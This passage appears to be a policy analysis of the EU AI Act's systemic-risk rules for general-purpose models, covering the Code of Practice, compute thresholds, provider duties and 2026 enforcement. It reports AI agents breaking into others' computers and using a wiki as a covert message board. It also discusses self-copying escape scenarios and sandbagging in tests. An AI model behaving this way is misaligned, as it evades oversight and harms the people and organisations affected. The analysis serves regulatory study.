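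The Charter's breadth is another difficulty. It has fifty articles on substantive rights, and a company that has to consider all of them may give each one little thought. Defenders of the broad approach can answer that harms to rights are happening now, and that a company able to train a frontier model can afford both a virologist and an expert on discrimination. The point about hiring experts is a fair answer about money, but it is less convincing about the attention of senior managers and of a small supervisory office. People who wanted different harms on the list competed for that attention when the Code of Practice was being drafted.

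### The fight over the Code's list of risks

The Act left it to the Code to help identify the types of systemic risk. The AI Office chose independent experts to lead the drafting, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part. The first draft, of November 2024, had a list of risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic. The list changed as follows:

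| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyberattacks | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
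| Large-scale manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | No entry of its own, but providers must look for risks to rights |

Most other risks to rights had a weaker position from early on. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) listed privacy violations, surveillance and sexual images made without consent under "additional risks for consideration". Signatories had to consider these when looking for further systemic risks, but didn't have to conclude that they were systemic.

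The drafters published the considerations behind their choices, which help to explain why they favoured catastrophic risks. They gave weight to harm that is fast, irreversible or within the power of a small group, a description that closely fits a home-made virus. They also asked whether a model's provider could assess the risk and whether somebody had already shown how to do so. Discrimination fits these criteria less well, because it often depends on how a customer uses the model, and the customer can sometimes correct it. The demand for established practice was more questionable, because it favoured risks that companies and researchers already studied, whether or not those were the most important.

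There was also a legal argument against treating discrimination as a systemic risk. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but much older systems can discriminate. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, conclude that large-scale discrimination may therefore fall outside the legal definition. They consider this a flaw in the Act, since discrimination on that scale can destabilise institutions.

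*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required signatories to select the systemic risks that were "significant enough" to need further assessment. They no longer had to assess the risk of discrimination. Some members of the European Parliament and civil-society groups objected that assessing risks to rights had become optional, although the AI Act names fundamental rights among the things it protects.

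Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, complained instead that speculative risks were crowding out risks for which there was evidence. Safety researchers, by contrast, wanted the catastrophic risks to stay mandatory.

The complaint about evidence is serious, because a provider can't easily check a safeguard against something that has never happened. But accepting it would rule out any action against a hazard like B, and the complaint is weaker for loss of control after recent intrusions by AI agents.

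ALLAI is a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, and its president took part in drafting the Code as an expert. It had long complained that the drafts treated rights as secondary. In *GPAI Code of Practice*, ALLAI welcomed the final Code because it no longer divided risks into "selected" and "other" and now required signatories to consider fundamental rights when identifying systemic risks.

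The safety researchers still got more of what they wanted. The final Code singles out weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation for particular attention. Rights campaigners won a duty to look for risks to rights, but discrimination lost the guaranteed place it had held in the first two drafts. Hugging Face's researchers didn't get the change of emphasis they wanted, because the final list kept loss of control and still omitted discrimination.

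Companies did, however, keep the power to decide how much risk is acceptable. ALLAI argues that commercial actors should not make such decisions, and complains that the drafting ended with closed workshops for providers. Kaminski and Selbst also report "intense lobbying" and say companies had privileged access to the latest text, but they think the Commission withstood the pressure to abandon the Code.

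ALLAI goes further and holds that no systemic risk is acceptable. Taken literally, that would rule out any model with even a slight chance of helping someone build a weapon, including models that are very useful to biologists. ALLAI also makes a more modest and better proposal, that a provider releasing a model despite a systemic risk should have to say what public benefit justifies the release. This is close to the proportionality test, and it would add to safety assessments, in which a company can describe a model's dangers at length without explaining why the public should bear them.

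Even a perfect list in the Code would have settled only part of the dispute, because a company that hasn't signed the Code has no duty to follow it. What that company must assess depends on the definition of "systemic risk" in the Act. In a note in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office pointed out that the term has to mean the same for every provider, including those that don't sign, and suggested that the list might belong in its own guidelines instead.

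## Systemic risk: what the legal definition includes and excludes

The legal definition of systemic risk is a single long sentence in Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives in full. It has four parts:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market".
- That impact comes from the models' reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
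- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

### The wording and the two catastrophes

The words "specific to" could exclude many risks from the definition. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so a risk that less advanced models also create is arguably not systemic. Hacker and colleagues drew that conclusion about discrimination. A provider could argue the same about biological weapons, since people made them before they had computers and anyone can find part of the method in a library. But the group whose virus wouldn't grow needed someone to find the mistake in its work, which a library couldn't do. If only the most advanced models can do that, the risk is specific to them. Loss of control meets this condition more easily, because an agent must be very capable to copy itself to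 outside servers and keep running there.

Reach means roughly how widely people and companies use a model. Reach and foreseeable effects are alternatives, so a model with only two hundred users can still pose a systemic risk if it could foreseeably help one of them start an epidemic. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" also includes harm that hasn't happened yet, so the definition can cover rare disasters like hazard B.

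The value chain is the series of companies between a model and its final user. One company trains the model, another builds it into a product, and a third uses the product. A defect can spread along this chain. If a model gives wrong doses for a drug, every medical app built on it may do the same. A virus, however, spreads from person to person, and the value chain plays no part once the group has the model's answer. A provider's lawyer could therefore argue that nothing was propagated across the chain.

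The better reading is that the dangerous capability is what spreads, since every product built on the model may offer the same help. It also covers the agent in the power grid, because any company that uses the same model may face the same behaviour. It works less well for a model that its developer never releases, because such a model has hardly any value chain.

### What recital 110 adds

Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Judges use them to interpret the law, but recitals create no duties of their own. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page leaves little doubt that the drafters had both catastrophes in mind. The risks it lists include lower barriers to making or using chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also lists models that copy themselves and models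 that can interfere with critical infrastructure, which together are close to the power grid story.

The list ends with an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". That scale is oddly small for a law meant to cover epidemics, but it probably does no harm, because the recital's examples are explicitly not exhaustive.

A provider therefore can't seriously claim that weapons or loss of control fall outside "systemic risk". But the recital describes kinds of risk, so a model that creates one of them isn't automatically covered. A specialised biological model may be very dangerous and still fall outside Chapter V because it isn't general-purpose.

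### Systemic risk in banks and on platforms

EU financial law used the term "systemic risk" before the AI Act did. The regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board in 2010 defines it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the economy. This kind of risk comes largely from the connections between institutions, so a supervisor who inspects one bank at a time can miss it. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, for example, banks became afraid to lend to one another, and companies that had never dealt with Lehman found it hard to borrow.

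The AI Act attributes the risk to the capabilities of models instead. One group of users could make the home-made virus with a single model, and no wider system would have to fail first. Suppose instead that thousands of trading agents, all built on mediocre models, react to one another and bring down a stock market. A financial supervisor would call that systemic, but it may fall outside Article 3(65) because no frontier capability caused it. Recital 110 mentions the effects of interaction, but it can't override the article's requirement that the risk be "specific to" such capabilities.

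The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, uses "systemic risk" differently. It lists categories of systemic risk, including illegal content and harm to elections, public security or minors, but gives no general definition. Its strictest duties apply to services with more than 45 million average monthly users in the Union, about a tenth of its population. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with these duties for ChatGPT, while Chapter V of the AI Act covers the models behind it.

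A frontier model with few users can fall under Chapter V of the AI Act. For catastrophic risks, this is a better choice than a trigger based on audience size, because a single user may be enough to cause harm with a weapon. Audience size is a sensible trigger for false election news, which does little damage if hardly anyone reads it.

However, *Recital 111* would also treat a model as presenting systemic risk if its reach gives it a significant impact on the internal market. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, considers risks such as bias, which become important when many people use a model, whether or not it is at the frontier. Including such risks is hard to reconcile with a definition that limits systemic risk to frontier capabilities.

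### How a model enters the category

The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a model can fall into the systemic-risk category. Either the model has high-impact capabilities, which assessors judge with technical tools such as benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do), or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

There is a shortcut on the first route. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb gives the number:

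compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text from which it learns. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. This gives the following results:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Above 10²⁵? |
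|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 300 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 3 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 100 billion | 17 trillion | 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice can arrive before the model is finished. This is an improvement on ordinary product-safety law, which doesn't require a toymaker to tell the Commission about a toy it is still designing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes that companies notify when they commit the resources for the main training run.

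The provider may rebut the presumption by arguing in its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics (European Commission, *Article 52*). The argument has to be based on the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). If the evidence is too weak, the Commission must reject the argument and the model stays in the systemic-risk category. Putting the burden of proof on the provider makes sense where a mistake could be irreversible, and the provider also knows the model best.

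The Commission can also *designate* a model that nobody has notified it about, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, benchmark results and the number of users (Prighter, *Annex XIII*). The European Commission has said that the level of autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive for models that run AI agents. Both are relevant to loss of control. A provider can ask for reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

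### Dangerous but no longer advanced

Suppose that one of the best models of 2026 can find the mistake that stops the group's virus from growing. Two years later, it can still find the mistake, and the virus would kill just as many people, but many models are now far better. The old model therefore no longer meets Article 3(64)'s test of matching the most advanced models, so the risk it creates is arguably no longer systemic. Under EU toy law, by contrast, a toy car that is too fast for a small child doesn't become acceptable because another company sells a faster one.

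The Commission's descriptions of systemic risk make it hard to argue that a model should be compared with the best models at the time of its release, and so stay in the category once it is there. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models, and in its questions and answers on the Act, it adds "at any given point in time".

The choice of comparison affects which models count as having high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest combining a model's scores on several benchmarks and comparing the result with that of a reference model, such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. If the Commission kept GPT-4o as the reference, the standard would be fixed, and an old model could not lose its high-impact status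 merely because others had improved. If it chose a stronger reference whenever the frontier advanced, old models would lose that status one after another. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks and thresholds every six months, but leave the choice of reference model to the authority.

Open models, which anyone can download, make the problem more urgent. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best of them were about three months behind the frontier on average. On a strict reading, Article 3(64) excludes a model that is even slightly behind, so an open model might never have high-impact capabilities in the legal sense. Yet it could soon provide help that previously only frontier models could, and its users could remove the safeguards. If the lag grew to a year, the same danger would arise later.

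Under a moving standard, an old model can still add danger after better ones become available. Chapter V requires the providers of the better models to reduce the risk, so a group that wants a weapon has good reason to choose the old model, whose provider no longer has to meet those duties. Defenders of a moving standard can say that the old model adds little danger, but this would be true only if the better models gave the same help.

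The compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations partly solves the problem because it is fixed. A model trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations stays above it however good later models are. But the presumption is rebuttable, so the provider of a new but mediocre model could argue that its model presents no systemic risk because other models have advanced further.

Erben and colleagues recommend that the threshold identify only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because better algorithms make it harder and harder to match a compute figure to a given capability. That would help a small office focus on the models where new dangers are likely to appear first. But if 30 models could help someone make a contagious virus, at least 10 of them would fall below the threshold.

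### Capability that training compute doesn't measure

A model can also be near the frontier and still fall below the compute threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb then gives:

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a third of the threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had built from V3 largely through *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well on reasoning tasks as o1, then one of OpenAI's best models. The operations used in reinforcement learning count towards the total, but DeepSeek could have used twice as much compute on it as on all of V3's original training and still stayed just below 10²⁵.

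Computing at the time of use is an even worse fit, because it isn't training. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to work through a problem in 1,000 tokens. If the user lets it work through ten million tokens, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁸, or 10,000 times as many. It may then solve a problem it couldn't solve before, even though its training compute hasn't changed. A group willing to wait could have a model work on its virus for days, and an agent could use the extra computing to plan its escape.

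Erben and colleagues list this kind of computing as one reason the link between training compute and capability has weakened. Another is that developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. The weaker link matters legally because recital 111 states that thresholds "should be strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

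Meyers and colleagues object in their paper for CERRE (2025) that a threshold based on a single measure departs from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technical method over another. The DeepSeek example supports their objection, because a developer that gets more capability from each operation can build an equally capable model and still avoid the presumption.

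The main defence of training compute is that it works well as a first filter. Companies can estimate it before they train a model, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model. It also tends to be highest at companies that can afford to comply. Erben and colleagues consider it the best measure available before deployment, despite its faults. They are probably right, but a first filter for catastrophic risk should err towards catching too many models, and R1 shows that training compute can miss some of the most capable ones.

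Benchmarks would catch a model like R1. Hobbhahn and colleagues combine tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, and exempt models that do badly on individual tests from the rest. They also suggest measures against companies that deliberately make a model underperform to avoid regulation. However, their method measures general ability, so a model with an unremarkable overall score may still be unusually good at helping people grow viruses. They warn that programming tests would be of little use for judging ability in biology.

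*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, also written for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a "dual-trigger" approach that would add tests for particular dangers to the tests of capability. This is the most promising fix because it comes closest to measuring danger directly, although the tests for dangers are still in development.

### Harm outside the Union

Article 3(65) requires a significant impact on the Union market even when the harm is mass death. On a literal reading, an epidemic would be a systemic risk because of its effect on the market, and the deaths would matter only as the cause of that effect. The wording reflects the limits of the EU's powers, since the Union can legislate only where its treaties allow and the AI Act is based mainly on its power to regulate the internal market.

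The requirement that a risk affect the Union market makes little difference if the disaster happens in the Union, since any event that killed 100,000 people there would affect the market. It also makes little difference for a contagious virus, which could reach Europe within days of being released in Brazil. A chemical weapon is different because its effects are local. Suppose a group uses a model to make nerve gas and kills 50,000 people in a city far from Europe. The effect on the Union market might be small, and the model's provider could claim that the risk was never systemic in the legal sense.

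Providers don't know in advance where an attacker will strike, and a model that can help someone attack a distant city can usually help someone attack Rotterdam as well. A provider that sells the same model with the same safeguards everywhere would therefore have to assess the risk, even if the attack might happen outside the Union. But if the provider sells a well-protected version in the Union and a weaker one elsewhere, the weaker version could help to kill a great many people, and the Act would barely apply to those deaths unless the harm reached the Union.

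### Can the Commission repair the definition?

Supporters of the Act can reply that the Commission's existing powers are enough to deal with these faults. Besides designating models, it can update the threshold and the annexes through *delegated acts*, which take effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Article 51 requires it to adopt such acts, when necessary, to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art and to add benchmarks.

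This reply is largely right about the weaknesses of training compute. The Commission could designate a model like R1 regardless of how much compute its developer used, or add a test that covers such models automatically. It would first have to notice the model, since a provider below the threshold might not notify the Commission. The scientific panel can help, and its 60 experts first met shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

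The reply is much weaker for old models. The Commission can designate a model only if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities, so an old model must still be compared with the frontier. The word "impact" gives the Commission some room, for instance if a great many people use an old open model. But updating the threshold by delegated act to reflect the state of the art could make the problem worse. If the Commission raised it to 10²⁶, the 300-billion-parameter model in the table would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, although it would be as dangerous as before.

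The Commission can't remove the reference to the Union market at all, because it is part of a definition.

The Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026 through the Omnibus but left Article 51 and its threshold unchanged. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) had reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, and that tens of models were expected to pass it in the following months. The Commission had not committed to an update.

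The threshold was still 10²⁵ in late 2026. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, but by then it appears not to have made any official list or designation public. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that the Commission first formally used its new powers in August, when it sent providers requests for information.

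The Commission made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note from early that year reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which could help it identify a dangerous model trained with little compute.

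## What providers must do and what the AI Office can enforce

Once a model falls into the systemic-risk category, its provider has four duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. In the summary by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, they come down to this:

- test the model for systemic risks
- assess those risks and reduce them
- keep track of serious incidents and report them
- protect the model, and the infrastructure it runs on, against theft and attack

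None of the four specifies how many tests a company should run or what it should do if one goes badly. Those details are in the Code of Practice. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part in full, which is easiest to understand by following one model through it.

### One model's route to the market

In this example, Heron is the model with 300 billion parameters from the earlier table on training compute. Its developer is an invented company that has signed the chapter and notified the Commission.

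The company first needs a *framework*, a document that sets out how it manages systemic risk in its models. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before Heron goes on the market. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of the approval. The framework includes the company's forecasts of when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now. The company must also state in the framework whether outsiders, such as governments, influence its decisions to release models, and it may answer that they don't.

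The company then lists the risks that Heron could create and decides which are systemic. Under the final Code, it must treat four as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which means distorting what large populations or powerful people believe or do.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. Heron might write one about the group whose virus won't grow and another about the agent in the power grid.

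Under the testing rules, testers must be at least as good at getting dangerous help out of Heron as the people who might misuse it, and they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also guard against *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does worse in a test than it could. The drafters consider at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most risks. These rules partly address the earlier worry that a skilful attacker could get more out of a model than the testers did.

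The company also has to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate". Words avoid the false precision of a made-up percentage, since nobody can calculate the chance that an agent will escape. But two companies could both write "moderate" for risks that differ by a factor of a thousand.

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company uses *risk tiers*, which it defines itself. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and there must be at least one that Heron hasn't reached. For biological weapons, the company might choose these:

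| Tier | What the model can do | What the company will do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain what is already in textbooks | Release it with ordinary monitoring |
| 2 | Help a trained biologist correct a failed experiment | Release it with filters, and full access only for vetted laboratories |
| 3 | Guide an untrained person through the whole process | Not release it |

Suppose the tests put Heron in tier 2. The company must include a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something, Heron may improve later, and users may find ways around the filters. If it finds the risk unacceptable with that margin included, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it continues. This applies to developing and using Heron as well as selling it, whereas a toymaker is free to build dangerous prototypes.

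The company chooses its own safeguards, but they have to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The company also has to protect Heron from theft, at least by a team comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. The chapter's definition of insider threats includes AI models, so the company should keep Heron in a closed environment from which it can't copy itself.

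A model is exempt from these security rules if anyone can download a more capable one. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief would download the better model instead, but it makes less sense for a model that might copy itself out of the provider's systems, since the availability of a better model doesn't prevent that.

Independent evaluators chosen by the company must also test Heron, unless it is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model" or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must count the missing evaluation as an extra uncertainty. The first exception is generous, because a model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference without ever having gone through this process. The company must know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.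 A frontier model should rarely qualify for this exception, since it would have to score no higher than the older model apart from minor differences.

Finally, the company sends the AI Office a *Model Report*, which explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions it would no longer do so. The public gets at most a summary. The full report is due by the time Heron goes on the market, but it can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company has sent an interim version with the main justification. Customers may therefore have Heron three weeks before the AI Office has the full report.

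The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. It might learn this almost at once in the case of the power grid agent, but the virus could take months, because the group won't tell anyone how it solved its problem.

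### Nobody has to approve the release

The company sets the criteria for acceptable risk, applies them to its own model and decides whether to release it. Outside evaluators can't stop the release, and the company only has to report whether and how their findings influenced its decision. The AI Office receives documents but doesn't have to approve anything.

Making companies set their criteria beforehand only partly secures the advantage CSET sees in it, which is that they can't raise their tolerance for risk when a release is due. A company can update its framework as long as it explains the change in a log and shows the AI Office the new version, and the chapter sets no minimum interval between an update and a release. Heron's developer could move "help a trained biologist" into tier 1 a week before the launch. Having to give the regulator its reasons in writing would be embarrassing but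 wouldn't prevent the change.

The difference from older kinds of product regulation is clearest side by side:

| | Heron | A high-pressure boiler | A new medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | The company | Lawmakers and standard-writers | A public authority |
| Who examines the product before sale | The company and, usually, evaluators it has chosen | The maker and a notified body | The company, then the authority |
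| Whose consent the company needs | Nobody's | The notified body's | The authority's |

A notified body couldn't simply take over the assessment of frontier models, because it certifies products against requirements that others have written. For Heron, it would have little to assess against except the company's own tiers.

Under a licensing system, like the one for medicines, the company bears the burden of delay because it can't sell its product until it convinces the authority. If Heron's report doesn't convince the AI Office, however, the office has to start a procedure while people are already using the model. The Code leaves the company to decide whether its model is too dangerous to put on the market. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in October 2026 that a company which calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't market it, according to cash.ch's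 *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

### Who has signed, and what signing changes

According to Tech Policy Press, the Code's signatories at the end of July 2026 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta had not signed, and xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

Meta still has the four duties of Article 55, but must find another way to show that it fulfils them. Signing the Code of Practice does not give a company a presumption of conformity, but it offers a clearer way to comply, probably with less paperwork and more trust from the regulator.

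A company that doesn't sign the Code of Practice has some room to argue about what it must do. For example, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, while Article 55 requires reports only "without undue delay" and doesn't specify a number of days.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). This deadline applies to OpenAI's o3, which the experts who led the drafting named in July 2025 as one of the most advanced models on the EU market.

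### From a letter to a recall

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and reserves its formal powers for cases where these aren't enough (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). Cornelißen (2026) sets out those powers by article in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

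Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a provider. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, or have others do so, and demand the access needed. Article 93 lets it order the provider to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission and the provider normally hold a structured dialogue before such an order. The provider can offer commitments during this dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding.

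Article 101 adds fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The two limits meet at a turnover of €500 million:

3% × €500 million = €15 million

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. A company with a turnover of €50 million could still be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, which matters because the system relies heavily on what companies report about themselves.

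### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, quotes the letters' title, "Simple request for information". Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Mätzler was closer to the events.

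The Commission sent two sets of letters. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports an interview in which Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about twenty received questions on copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission enclosed guidance on how outsiders should evaluate a model, which suggests it wasn't satisfied with how companies were doing this.

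By then, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about another episode, in which its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Next Web had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew of the episode weeks before the company confirmed it publicly, but according to Cornelißen, a Commission spokesman wouldn't say when the incident report had arrived. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's duties covered these incidents.

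On 11 September the same spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The EU's cybersecurity agency was by then testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was also building its own secure test environments.

The tone hardened in October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the affair as the law's first test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account of that article, adds that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) said the AI Office was investigating both companies, which was probably too strong, because in November Virkkunen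 still described investigations as a possible next step.

On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. All the companies had answered the August letters, and the AI Office was still analysing the replies.

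In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explains the new questions by saying that the companies do report incidents but the Commission lacks an overall picture. She says the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A duty to report incidents only helps if the company notices them, and there may be no complaints to alert it when an agent secretly copies itself.

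By early December 2026, the Commission appears to have announced no fine against a model provider and no order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. On 2 December it sent Google, Apple and Meta requests for information about apps that create fake nude images, but it did so under the Digital Services Act (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

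A new regulator has to gather evidence that will hold up in court, so four months without a penalty is not strong evidence that it is failing. But the companies released several new frontier models in that time.

### Thirty-six people

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. A Commission official gave Tech Policy Press similar figures of 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, out of 145 in the AI Office. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

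A rough calculation gives an idea of the workload. Suppose ten companies each release two frontier models a year, and the AI Office wants to repeat the tests for the four mandatory risks, at 20 business days each:

10 × 2 × 4 × 20 = 1,600 days of work for a test team

At 220 working days a year, that would keep just over seven teams busy. With five people per team, the AI Office would need about 36 people, which would take up the entire unit and leave no one to read incident reports.

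The AI Office can check a few results instead of repeating every test, bring in outside experts, and rely on the evaluators whom signatories must already involve. The European Commission says the Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. Thirty-six skilled people can find the weak points in ten companies' reports, but they would struggle if two companies had serious incidents in the same month while a third was about to release a new model.

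Most outsiders who have examined the AI Office's size want it to be bigger. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended 100 people for AI safety alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The drafters were just as worried about whom the Commission could hire. They pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which pays technical experts far more than is usual in government and recruits them in California, although it has no regulation to enforce. They also complained that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following frontier AI research. That may be changing, as the office presented an overview of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's advisory forum in November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act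 Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Who should define "safe"?

With a larger staff, the AI Office would still be checking companies against criteria the companies wrote. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that this is a deeper problem than staffing. Providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and they present these decisions as technical when they are partly value judgements.

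One of her examples is how OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that Astra could have helped if it had not refused. This is the cautious choice, but other companies could score refusals differently. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 dangerous questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses 50. OpenAI's method gives a score of 90%. Leaving out the refusals gives 40 out of 50, or 80%, and counting them as failures gives 40%. If a company's tier 2 began at 60%, only the last method would keep the model in tier 1.

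The Code requires companies to give testers the means to find refusals that make a model look less capable than it is, so a score of 40 would be hard to defend. But the company still decides that tier 2 begins at 60 rather than 30.

The usual reply is that regulators don't know enough to prescribe the answer. Martino Lena largely agrees, calling fixed safety standards overly optimistic given how fast the technology is moving. The people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that build them. If the AI Office had prescribed a list of tests in 2025, companies would also have had a reason to run only those tests. CSET adds that the chapter gives companies freedom but is still much stricter than most companies' practices when it came out.

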